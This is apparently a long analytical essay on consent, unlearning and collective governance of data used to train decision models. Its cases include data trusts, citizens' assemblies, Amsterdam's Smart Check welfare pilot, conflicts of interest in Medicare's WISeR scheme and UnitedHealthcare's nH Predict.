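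To check whether a model has forgotten deleted records, researchers often use a membership inference attack, which tries to tell those records from ones the model never saw. The attack might use the model's errors, because models often do better on their own training data. If the attack is right only half the time, it is no better than guessing, though a better attack might still succeed.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) objects that such tests check only a model's predictions and ignore its intermediate features, the internal patterns it uses to make those predictions. These features may still hold information from the deleted data. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) goes further and argues that existing unlearning methods are inconsistent with the field's original definition of unlearning. A supplier that says its model has "unlearned" a patient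 should therefore say which method it used and which tests the model passed.

Ruth couldn't check the claim herself, because her record is probably so ordinary that removing it would hardly change her score. An auditor could learn more by inspecting the list of records used in training. If the model is a logistic regression, the auditor could also retrain it without Ruth's row and compare the weights, which should be almost identical if the data and settings are the same. Training a neural network involves chance, so two runs with the same data and settings can produce different weights, and the auditor would have to rely more on logs and saved copies.

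### When regulators can order a model destroyed

Withdrawing consent under the GDPR doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful. *Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data* (Phuyal, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) points out that the regulation also doesn't explain what should happen once the data have been used to train a model. The hospital must stop using Ruth's record for future training if it has no other legal ground, but it is less clear whether it must also retrain version 1.

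The European Data Protection Board said in Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the chance of someone obtaining the training data, by extracting them from the model or by querying it, is insignificant. Otherwise, data protection law still applies to the model itself, and a request for erasure may apply to it too.

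The opinion also covers models that a developer trained unlawfully. A regulator can fine the developer, restrict use of the data or order it to erase part of the dataset. If that isn't enough, the regulator can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, as long as the measure is proportionate. The GDPR doesn't apply to running a model that is truly anonymous, but it still covers the new records the model scores.

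A small logistic regression will often count as anonymous, so a hospital may have no legal duty to remove Ruth's influence from it, even though removal would be easy. A large neural network is more likely to reveal its training data, and so more likely to fall under the law, but removing one record's influence from it is much harder.

American regulators have made companies destroy models in several cases. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts but had kept them. The order required the company to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its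 Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

These orders stop a company from keeping the benefits of data it obtained or kept improperly, but they don't give an individual patient the right to have a lawful model retrained. The FTC also has little power over public agencies and non-profit hospitals. If an American hospital relied on a patient's signed authorisation, the patient can revoke it under HIPAA, except to the extent that the hospital has already acted on it.

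### What a withdrawal promise can truthfully say

A hospital that tells patients they can "withdraw at any time" should explain what will happen and when. If it retrains its model from scratch every January, it could tell Ruth:

> If you withdraw, we will leave your record out of all new training from tomorrow. The model we use now has already learned from it, and we will keep using that model until January. We will train the next version from scratch without your record. We can't undo decisions we have already made with the current model. We will keep using it to estimate your risk unless you also turn off scoring.

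With annual retraining, people who withdraw at random times would wait six months on average, and at most a year, for a model trained without their data. The hospital could shorten the wait for a small model by retraining it every month. It can promise a maximum wait only if it keeps no other copy of the old model in use and controls every later model built from its weights. If a vendor or another hospital has a copy, the hospital must disclose this in the promise or require them by contract to replace the copy by the same date.

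An organisation that uses approximate unlearning can say that it has tried to reduce the record's influence and that a named test found no trace of it, but it shouldn't say that it has removed the record from the model. If it can't retrain the model, it should tell people, before they agree, that their permission will be permanent for that version. Some may refuse for that reason, and they should be able to do so before training starts.

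## Can a data trust or a citizens' panel agree or refuse on people's behalf?

One patient's refusal usually changes a model very little, but if everyone like her refused at once, the hospital might have to change its plans or its terms. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason for people to decide about data together. It cites research on "data leverage", the pressure users can put on a company by withholding their data, corrupting it or giving it to a competitor.

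Each claimant at Joan's care agency had reason to accept bonus hours in return for their records, although the model built from those records would cut the average award by much more than the bonus added. A body that spoke for all 1,000 claimants could have refused to hand over any records unless the agency promised to limit the cuts.

### Putting rights in trust

*Bottom-up data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019) proposed a legal form for such a body. A trust is an arrangement from English law in which trustees hold something for the benefit of other people, as when an aunt looks after a child's inheritance. Members of a data trust would transfer to the trustees their legal rights over their records, such as the rights to see a file, have it erased or move it to another organisation. The trustees would use everyone's rights together, on terms the members accepted when they joined.

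Delacroix and Lawrence propose putting rights in trust because some lawyers had denied that data itself could be. A legal report for the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, had concluded that data isn't property in the sense that trust law requires. Delacroix and Lawrence answer that trusts often hold rights against somebody else. For example, a trustee who looks after a bank account holds a right to payment from the bank on the beneficiary's behalf, rather than any particular banknotes. A trustee could hold a right to see a medical file in the same way.

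Trustees would owe the members undivided loyalty. This is stricter than an ordinary duty of care, which requires only reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Trustees may take a salary, but they can't otherwise profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with the members'. If a member sues, the trustees must show they acted loyally and prudently, and a court can enforce the trust.

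There would be many trusts with different aims. One might open its members' records to most medical research, while another might refuse all commercial use. People could choose a trust while they were well instead of reading a consent form in a hospital bed, and switch if they changed their minds. Leaving could be difficult because some records describe several people, and Delacroix and Lawrence let each trust set its own rules for separating such records. Leaving also wouldn't change a model that a hospital had already trained.

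The members of a cooperative own and govern it, usually with one vote each. A data trust can look a lot like a cooperative, for example if its terms require the trustees to consult the members at every step. The two differ most when members stop attending meetings, or when most of them want something that would hurt the rest. Trustees must still treat all the members impartially, whereas a cooperative's board generally answers to the cooperative as a whole.

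### What the trustees could do for Joan

The trustees can only use rights that the members have. The Data Trusts Initiative, a research programme based at the University of Cambridge, calls such rights a prerequisite for any data trust. Joan has few rights that would help. Under the GDPR, the right to move data covers only data that an organisation uses on the basis of consent or a contract, so it doesn't apply to her agency, which relies on its public task. The right to erasure also has an exception for public tasks. A trust with every claimant as a member could object for all of them, but the agency might still be able to override the objections.

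Delacroix and Lawrence acknowledge a similar weakness with credit agencies, which also score people without their consent. They expect a trust to press these agencies for openness and better terms, since it could seldom take the data away.

It is unclear whether European law lets people delegate their rights to data access, erasure and portability. The GDPR allows a non-profit body to complain to a regulator or go to court on someone's behalf, but Delacroix and Lawrence read this as not extending to those rights, and they think new legislation would be needed. California's privacy law already lets an authorised agent make requests for a consumer.

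Even so, each claimant in Joan's trust could ask for her own file today and give the trustees a copy. With 600 files, the trustees could compare the awards of people who live alone with those of similar people who live with a relative, and discover the 12-hour deduction. Joan couldn't find that pattern in her own file. The trust wouldn't need the agency's permission to do this, and it could publish the result or use it in an appeal.

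### Could the agency itself be the trustee?

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, would put the duty of loyalty on the companies that hold the data. Doctors and lawyers know things that could hurt their clients, so the law requires them to be loyal. Balkin argues that online companies are in a similar position and calls them "information fiduciaries". He would offer them tax breaks and other incentives to accept the role, but thinks the duties should still let them make money from the data.

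Delacroix and Lawrence compare such a company to a doctor who earns a commission on the drugs she prescribes. Lina Khan and David Pozen similarly objected in 2019 that the directors of most large American technology companies already owe a duty to shareholders under Delaware law, and that a company that profits from exploiting its users' data can't be loyal to both shareholders and users. They also feared that the idea would distract lawmakers from stronger remedies, such as limits on the companies' size or business models.

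Balkin has replied that directors may pursue profit only within the law, so a statute could put users first. This is a fair answer to the point about Delaware, but such a statute would have to forbid some profitable uses of data, and most of the users' protection would then come from those prohibitions. Joan's agency has no shareholders, but it has a budget and gains when her hours fall, so it would be a poor trustee for her even if everyone who worked there meant well.

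### What the pilots produced

Between December 2018 and March 2019, the Open Data Institute ran three government-funded data trust pilots. One concerned the illegal wildlife trade and another food waste. The third, in the London borough of Greenwich, looked at parking data and at sensors on the heating system of a council-owned housing block. Its organisers interviewed officials and potential data users, and the public participation charity Involve worked with residents and designed a way for the trust to make decisions.

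These pilots were feasibility studies that ended with reports and recommendations. They used a looser definition of a data trust than Delacroix and Lawrence's, since the Open Data Institute states that its data trusts "are not legal trusts". The institute found a great deal of interest among organisations that wanted access to data, and its chief executive called for funding to take pilots such as the wildlife one further. According to UKAuthority's *ODI says data trust pilots highlight potential*, the institute found it hard to estimate how much effort a trust would take to build and run.

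The Data Trusts Initiative came closer to the original proposal. Gardner (2022) announced its first two pilots, one in the Devon town of Brixham and one attached to Born in Scotland, a study of pregnancies and the children born from them. University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2023) lists a third, the General Practice Data Trust. The Scottish pilot was funded from 2021 to 2025, and its researchers presented findings to the Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law (2025) that included participants' views on how to govern data. In *Unlocking the promise of UK health data*, Redhead, Bowden and colleagues (2025) were still considering the case for a charitable trust for GP records. It is unclear whether any of the three ever took control of members' rights or refused a request for data.

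Cooperatives have made more progress than data trusts. Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021) surveyed 45 people who worked on data trusts and similar projects. It found that existing projects performed many of a data trust's functions, but that performing all of them "remains a challenge". One of its three case studies was MIDATA, a Swiss non-profit cooperative. People keep copies of their health data in a MIDATA account and decide for themselves whether to release them to each research project. The cooperative's members vote on how to run it.

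The MIDATA cooperative shows that patients can own and govern a working data platform. But each person still gives or refuses consent individually, and the hospital keeps the original records. If the hospital has a legal ground to train a model on its own files, it doesn't need to ask the cooperative.

The European Union's Data Governance Act has regulated data intermediaries, which are services that help people share data, since September 2023. These services, including data cooperatives, must notify a national authority, can't use the data for their own purposes, and must act in the best interests of the people they serve, a duty that resembles a trustee's. According to the act's preamble, GDPR rights are personal and people can't waive them, so a cooperative can advise and negotiate for its members but can't take their rights away. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving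 these rules into another law, the Data Act, and making registration voluntary. People who joined an unregistered service could then have less protection.

### A jury for data

Kyi and colleagues propose a consent assembly, which wouldn't require people to join anything. It adapts the citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen members of the public study a question and make recommendations. Ireland used such assemblies before its referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion.

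A regulator or a company would start with a written request describing the planned use of data, the reasons for it and its likely effects. A neutral organiser, perhaps the data protection authority, would then invite people at random, typically between 10,000 and 30,000. It would select between 30 and 200 of those who volunteered, using a lottery that balanced age, gender, income and perhaps attitudes to privacy. Panel members could get pay, travel costs and childcare, as jurors sometimes do.

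The members would then question the company, independent lawyers, engineers and campaigners before discussing the request in small groups. They could accept it, reject it or accept it with conditions, such as a limit on how long the company keeps the data. Under Kyi and colleagues' proposal, a recommendation would go forward only if at least 75% of members supported it. If the technology or the law changed, a new set of members would reconsider the request. Anyone who disliked the outcome could opt out individually.

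Under the 75% rule, the assembly makes no recommendation if 60 of its 100 members want to approve a fraud model and 40 don't. Whether the welfare office can then go ahead depends on the default set by whoever wrote the rules. If the office needs the assembly's approval, the 40 have blocked the model, but if only a rejection can stop it, the 60 have let it through. Close votes may be uncommon, since research on earlier assemblies found that three-quarters of their proposals won over 90% support. But members of those assemblies often wrote the proposals themselves, and it is easier to agree on those than on a company's plan.

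An assembly's approval wouldn't be consent under the GDPR, which requires each person's own specific agreement. Kyi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that assemblies could set defaults that individuals can change, or that lawmakers could add a new legal ground for processing data. Nobody has tested the proposal. The paper includes a story in which an assembly refuses to let a start-up train an image generator on people's old uploads, but the researchers made up both the case and the assembly's decision.

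To keep the number of assemblies manageable, each would consider a purpose, such as detecting benefit fraud, instead of one company's system. But an assembly that approved the purpose might never see the particular model, and a model can go wrong in ways that people couldn't foresee from its purpose alone.

### Smart Check

Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients about a model that would judge people like them. Caseworkers in the city check welfare applications and send doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. An official quoted in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) said more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworkers' first check. The city hoped to investigate fewer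 people, find a larger share of incorrect applications and save €2.4 million a year.

The final model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It was an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how much each feature adds to a score. Anyone who scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The developers trained the algorithm on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found two problems with this data. The city admitted that its label, "investigation worthy", was open to interpretation. And more than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

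The second problem would make the scores too high. For example, exactly half the training cases might deserve investigation but only 7% of new applications, with the two sets otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. Correcting for the lower rate means multiplying these odds by 0.07/0.93, which gives about 0.096 to 1. The model would send people at the cut-off to investigators as more likely than not to have a problem, when only roughly 9% of them had one. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

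### The Participation Council's advice

The Participation Council, a group of up to 15 people including benefit recipients and their advocates, advised the city on welfare. Officials presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021 and met with it twice more. One member, Anke van der Vliet, recalled that the council wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?"

In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data in this way was disproportionate. According to the city's own account on the research platform Openresearch.amsterdam, the council also thought it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of fraud, and objected to the use of algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control.

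The city followed part of this advice. It removed age and other variables that could introduce bias, and reduced the number of features. But it carried on with the project, which its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the whole council would never have supported the idea because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefit system. Its members had some reason to feel strongly, because nearly 35,000 parents had been wrongly labelled as fraudsters in a national childcare benefits scandal.

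### A bias that changed direction

In May 2022 the city tested the model on about a year of recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Whether the model looked biased against foreigners depended on how one measured fairness. It wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong more often about the Dutch (39.6%) than the non-Dutch (33.3%).

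The city chose to equalise the first measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That is a reasonable choice, but a moral one, and the council's members knew more than most data scientists about how an investigation affects the person being investigated.

To correct the bias, the developers reweighted the training data. They gave more weight to Western applicants who had deserved investigation and non-Western applicants who hadn't, and less weight to the opposite cases. On the test data, Western and non-Western applicants were then almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged. But the correction also widened the gap on the second measure and made the model more likely to flag innocent full-time parents.

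In 2023 the city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Sources give different dates for this pilot: June to August in Lighthouse Reports, April to August in Openresearch.amsterdam, and April to July in the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*. According to the Pulitzer Center story, officials had set March as the start.

| Who did the screening | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
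|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, 2022 test | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, 2022 test | Almost equal | The city did not try to correct this |
| Reweighted model, 2023 pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The 22% gap may be partly due to chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% gap would mean that it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. A gap that large, in either direction, would occur about one time in six even if the model treated both sexes alike. The city's analysis of bias in the pilot was inconclusive.

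Accounts of the model's accuracy also conflict. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model seemed to do better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people. Lighthouse Reports, which got the city to run tests on the underlying data, found that investigations increased and that the model was hardly any better at identifying applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse's account is more convincing because it gives its method and figures, though the city couldn't reproduce all of its own earlier results.

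Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city couldn't be sure of preventing discrimination. Elected councillors agreed the following April. The city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to using caseworkers, who its own analysis had found were also biased.

### A voice without a veto

Citizen participation changed the list of features, and Openresearch.amsterdam concludes that it "played a crucial role". But on the main question the Participation Council could only advise, and the city overrode its advice for 20 months. When Groot Wassink stopped the project, he cited the pilot's results. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had also called that month for it to end. The Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024.

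Consultation may even have helped the project survive. The city removed the variables the council disliked, which made the model easier to defend, and it could truthfully report that it had listened to claimants. A panel that objects to a whole project but can only suggest improvements risks helping it survive in the same way.

A veto in March 2022 would have spared nearly 1,600 applicants from screening by a faulty model. It might also have kept the city from finding useful evidence of bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which it examined while developing Smart Check. Organisations seldom check for such bias before they introduce a model. Van der Vliet said that claimants had always known the old system discriminated, but now they had figures.

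The council could have got both benefits if it had been able to decide on training and scoring separately. It could have let the city train the model and test it without consequences, but refused to let the model screen live applications until the council had seen the results. The May 2022 test worked this way, except that the city alone decided what to do afterwards.

### When the majority isn't at risk

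A group decision binds even the people who disagree with it. About 35,000 people in Amsterdam were on welfare at the end of 2024, in a city of more than 900,000, so a random panel of 100 residents would include about four of them. If all four voted against a fraud model, the other 96 could still approve it and exceed the 75% that Kyi and colleagues require.

Kyi and colleagues propose separate assemblies for groups with particular concerns. For Smart Check, that would mean a panel of claimants, which is roughly what the Participation Council was. But taxpayers also have a legitimate interest in preventing fraud, and a panel of only people who might be investigated could reject a good model. A fairer arrangement might require approval from both a general panel and a claimants' panel, with elected councillors deciding in public if the two disagreed.

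Claimants disagree too, and a joint refusal may deny some of them help they want. In the NHS deliberation on opt-outs, survivors of domestic abuse and other people with more to fear from misuse supported individual choice more strongly than the main panel did. Any collective scheme should therefore still let individuals opt out of being scored as well as of having their data used for training.

Delacroix and Lawrence worry that only people who already understand data would join a trust, so they consider automatically placing everyone else in a publicly funded default trust, much as some countries enrol workers in a pension. The trust would frequently remind members that they can leave, though Delacroix and Lawrence still urge caution about the paternalism involved. England's experience suggests that many members would still not know they could opt out. If trustees agreed on behalf of those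 members, their authority would come more from the trust's organisers than from the members.

### Who pays the trustees?

Trustees need lawyers, engineers and probably liability insurance. If the companies that want the data pay for each permit, the trust earns more when it says yes. A trust that cost €300,000 a year to run and charged €30,000 a permit would have to approve ten projects a year to cover its costs. Its trustees may then approve projects they should refuse. That would breach their duty of loyalty, but a member would have to notice the breach and go to court.

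Public funding avoids that pressure but creates another when the government itself wants to train the model. Delacroix and Lawrence ask whether the state should pay data trustees as some states pay doctors, and whether a professional body should oversee them. A levy on every organisation that trains models on public records would be safer, because the trust's income wouldn't depend on whether it agreed or refused. Assemblies need less permanent funding, but whoever picks the experts and writes the briefing can influence the result. Kyi and colleagues cite studies in which members saw through attempts to influence them. That is encouraging, but members can't easily notice when a fact has been left out of the briefing.

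### Stopping the decision instead of the data

A trust that controls its members' records may still not affect the decisions made about those members. If 400 of Joan's 1,000 fellow claimants withhold their records through a trust, the agency can still train a model on the other 600, or buy one trained on claimants in another city, and use it on everyone.

The trust could bargain over decisions only if the agency badly needed its members' records, perhaps because they included almost everyone with a rare condition. It could then ask for a limit on cuts or a right to a human assessor. Most groups won't have that leverage, and the people who most need protection may be the hardest to organise.

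The Participation Council, by contrast, had no control over the 3,400 case files, but it could comment on the features, the number of applicants affected and whether the city should use a model at all. If a law had required the council's approval before Smart Check screened its first live application, and again for each new version, the council could have stopped the model regardless of whose records had trained it. Elected councillors could have kept the power to overrule the council by a public vote. Before the pilot, officials only told the councillors that it was about to start.

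## What changes when the company that collects the data also makes the decision?

Amsterdam ran Smart Check itself, so its alderman could end the pilot and its councillors could question him about it. Many public bodies and insurers instead hire a vendor to supply the records system, the model or the decision service. The same vendor may hold people's records, train a model on them and help decide what those people get. If Joan's care agency hired such a vendor, her consent form might look the same, but the company asking for her records could earn money from what happened to her afterwards.

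### What counts as a conflict of interest

The US Institute of Medicine defined a conflict of interest in 2009 as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is what the professional is meant to serve, such as a patient's welfare. The secondary interest is often money, and is usually acceptable in itself. The definition draws on Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher who wrote about doctors' finances in 1993.

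A vendor can have a conflict of interest under this definition even if all its decisions are correct. A judge who owns shares in a company should step down from that company's case, even though she might rule fairly, because the other side can't inspect her motives. Thompson judged how serious a conflict was by how likely the secondary interest was to influence the decision and how much harm that influence could do.

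Joan's agency already has a conflict of interest, since it saves money when her hours fall. Bringing in a vendor can add a second conflict. It can also remove a check on mistakes, because a company that collects the data, trains the model and makes the decisions controls most of the evidence that could show it was wrong.

### Choosing what the model predicts

Whoever chooses what a model is trained to predict partly decides who gets help. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial model that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the model underestimated how ill Black patients were. At the score that triggered automatic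 enrolment in the extra care, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than White patients.

Cost is a convenient label for a vendor that sells to insurers, because claims files already contain it and insurers want to know which patients will be expensive. That doesn't prove the developer chose it for financial reasons. When Obermeyer's team reported the problem, the developer confirmed it and worked with them on a label that combined cost with health, which reduced the bias by 84%. Still, finding the problem required outsiders who could compare the scores with patients' medical records.

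### Refusals that train the next model

A vendor that reviews requests for treatment also produces new data, because each refusal can become a label. Suppose it reviews 1,000 requests for a back injection, of which 900 meet the insurer's rules. It refuses 200 requests, including all 100 that don't meet the rules and 100 that do. Ten of the wrongly refused patients appeal, and eight win. If the vendor labels all the refusals that still stand as "not covered", its training file will contain 192 cases with that label when it should contain 100.

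The next model will learn to refuse about 19% of these requests, although the correct figure is 10%. If the vendor tests it on other records from the same file, the model will look accurate when it repeats the mistake. Patients who never got the injection can't supply the missing evidence either, because nobody will find out whether it would have helped them.

Joan's agency could create the same loop by training on its model's awards, but a vendor that earns money from refusals has less reason to look for the error. The vendor could avoid much of the problem by sending a random sample of requests to reviewers with no stake in the answer and training on their decisions.

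### Who writes the consent form

A company that wants records for training has a reason to describe the training briefly. In the NYU Langone survey, fewer patients agreed to the note-drafting software after a fuller description. If agreement to training fell by as much, a vendor asking 1,000 patients would get about 260 more records with the short description. The people who write it might sincerely believe that patients prefer short forms.

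Phrases such as "to improve our services" in a consent form are dangerous because they could cover a model that books appointments or one that refuses claims. Many patients don't see a form at all. Under HIPAA, a vendor can de-identify a hospital's records and use them for its own purposes if its contract with the hospital allows that. The patient isn't a party to that contract, which the vendor may have drafted.

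### What a wrongful refusal is worth

Pay can create the most direct conflict. Suppose an insurer lets a vendor keep 10% of every claim it refuses, so refusing a $10,000 claim earns $1,000. Patients appeal 10% of refusals, and 80% of the appeals succeed. The vendor has to return its fee when it loses an appeal, which happens in 10% × 80% = 8% of cases. If it refuses care that a patient needs, it therefore earns on average

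$1,000 × (1 − 0.08) = $920.

Taking back the fee removes only $80 of the gain. To cancel the remaining $920, the insurer would have to add a penalty of $11,500 for each overturned refusal (0.08 × $11,500 = $920), which is more than the treatment costs. If refusing a claim costs the vendor $200 more in staff time than approving one, the remaining gain is $720 and the penalty needed falls to $9,000.

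The result depends heavily on how many patients appeal.

| Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeed | Average gain from refusing needed care | Penalty that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | $600 | $1,500 |
| 10% | 80% | $920 | $11,500 |
| 0.2% | 90% | $998 | About $555,000 |

An appeals process can be fair to everyone who uses it and still have almost no effect on the vendor. A wrongful refusal is more profitable when the patient is too ill or confused to appeal, so the vendor has the strongest incentive to wrongly refuse these patients.

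### WISeR: a share of the savings

Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, is now trialling a payment scheme of this kind, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, started the trial on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers about a dozen services, including steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds.

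CMS chose six technology companies. They now carry out the reviews, while Medicare's existing contractors keep their other roles, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). A doctor can ask the company for approval before treatment. If the doctor doesn't, the claim is held after treatment until the same company reviews it. The companies volunteered for the scheme, but patients and doctors in the six states can't leave it.

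According to CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025), software may approve a request by itself, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. The company doesn't issue the payment. However, the Medicare contractor approves or denies the claim based on the company's decision, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

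CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains how a refusal earns money. CMS starts with the average amount Medicare pays for that service in the region, subtracts a discount for claims its contractors would have refused anyway, and applies the company's payment rate and a multiplier for quality. EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that has sued CMS for records about the scheme, puts the company's share at up to 20% of the savings. For a $10,000 service and a 3% discount, a company at that ceiling would receive

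$10,000 × 0.97 × 0.20 = $1,940

before any change for quality. Approving the request would earn it nothing.

### CMS's defence of the payments

CMS's case starts from the fact that traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service. This gives them a financial interest in doing more, and some patients get procedures that can't help them. The application document cites an estimate that Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. It also cites an earlier program that required approval for repeated ambulance trips, and an evaluation found no harm to quality of care or access to it. A reviewer who gains from refusing treatment could be seen as offsetting the doctor's incentive to provide more of it.

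CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the payment rules discourage wrongful refusals. A company gets one payment per patient for a service, however often the doctor resubmits the request, and pays for every extra review itself. It loses that payment if a later request or an appeal succeeds. CMS audits decisions, cuts the pay of inaccurate companies and can remove them from the scheme.

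These rules improve on the simple example, in which patients could only appeal, because doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. But the cost of handling resubmissions deters a company only from refusing doctors who will persist. If a doctor gives up after one refusal, the company is paid as though the care had been unnecessary.

The right to appeal is also limited, because a doctor can't appeal a refused request. The doctor first has to warn the patient that Medicare will probably not pay, carry out the procedure, bill Medicare and have the claim denied. A patient who can't risk a bill for a nerve stimulator is unlikely to reach an appeal.

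The payment cuts for poor quality seem too small to deter wrongful refusals on their own. According to EFF's September 2026 account of the released records, low scores reduce payments by only 5–10%. Suppose a company earns $1,000 per refusal and makes 800 correct refusals and 200 wrong ones. If 8% of the wrong ones are overturned, it keeps 984 fees, or $984,000. A 10% cut reduces that to $885,600, which is still more than the $800,000 it would have earned by approving the 200 requests and keeping a perfect score.

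If the company made fewer than about 97 wrong refusals, the cut would cost it more than those refusals brought in. Above that number, each additional wrong refusal earns it about $828, because the percentage cut stops rising. Any further deterrent has to come from the threat of losing the contract, which depends on how willing CMS is to dismiss a company it would then have to replace.

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) exempts doctors from review if they submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and the company approves at least 90% of them. The company earns no refusal payments from exempt doctors. So if a doctor has made ten requests and the company has refused one, refusing a second would bring a payment and keep the doctor under review. But reviewing a doctor who is nearly always right costs money and yields few refusals, so a company might prefer to exempt that doctor.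 CMS forbids companies to set the threshold above 90%.

### WISeR's first year

The early results are poor, though they don't show that the payments caused wrongful refusals. EFF found that two companies had refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. CMS had chosen services prone to waste, so waste, missing paperwork or the companies' incentives could explain a high refusal rate. Only a blind second review of the same requests could separate these causes.

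Delays are better documented. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old, although the limit was three days. CMS told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter, in Arizona, blamed a rushed start and said that technical faults hadn't affected its clinical reviews. In April, sixteen hospitals in Washington State reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

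The companies did not always follow their financial interest. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, in Ohio, warned CMS that its software wasn't ready and said it would approve every request automatically until it was. It would have earned nothing from those approvals.

CMS postponed two of the services in April, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. The health department had argued that its notice was only guidance, but GAO concluded in May that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. WISeR continues under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026, and Congress could use the next spending law to stop it.

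In WISeR, vendors' pay depends on their decisions, but patients' records aren't known to train the system that judges them. EFF says little is known about the vendors' algorithms, including what data they were trained on. CMS says its policies limit how the vendors can use patient information, and its data agreements with them restrict use to authorised purposes. Nobody asked the patients about the review or the software.

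### nH Predict and the length of a nursing home stay

Medicare Advantage pays private insurers a set amount for each member, and the insurers cover that person's care. A shorter nursing home stay saves them money, although they must spend at least 85% of their revenue on care and quality improvement. UnitedHealthcare is the largest of these insurers. In 2020, its parent group bought naviHealth, which manages patients' care after they leave the hospital.

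naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of about six million earlier patients and estimates how long the patient will need care. In a lawsuit filed in November 2023, families allege that UnitedHealthcare used it to stop paying for care that doctors still thought necessary. Payerchin, in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, reported at the time that the case could involve thousands of people in 21 states.

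UnitedHealth replied that the tool, nH Predict, doesn't make coverage decisions. It said the tool is a guide to what help a patient may need, and that staff base decisions on Medicare's criteria and the member's plan. That may be formally correct, but the news site STAT reported that naviHealth managers had told employees to keep stays within 1% of the tool's prediction. For an average stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours, which would leave the staff very little to decide. Under the reasoning of the EU's Court of Justice in *SCHUFA*, a prediction that staff follow this closely could itself count as the decision.

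The families also allege that the tool has a 90% error rate, because patients who appealed won about nine times in ten. But by their account, only about 0.2% of members appeal. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, leaving 9,980 refusals that nobody tested. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. Still, with so few appeals, an insurer could make many mistakes and lose little money.

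The tool's predictions could also have created the evidence that supported them. Suppose patients of a certain kind need 20 days, the tool predicts 17, and the insurer stops paying on day 17. Most patients then go home, and their records show stays of 17 days. If naviHealth added those records to its database, the prediction would appear correct. It isn't publicly known whether naviHealth did this.

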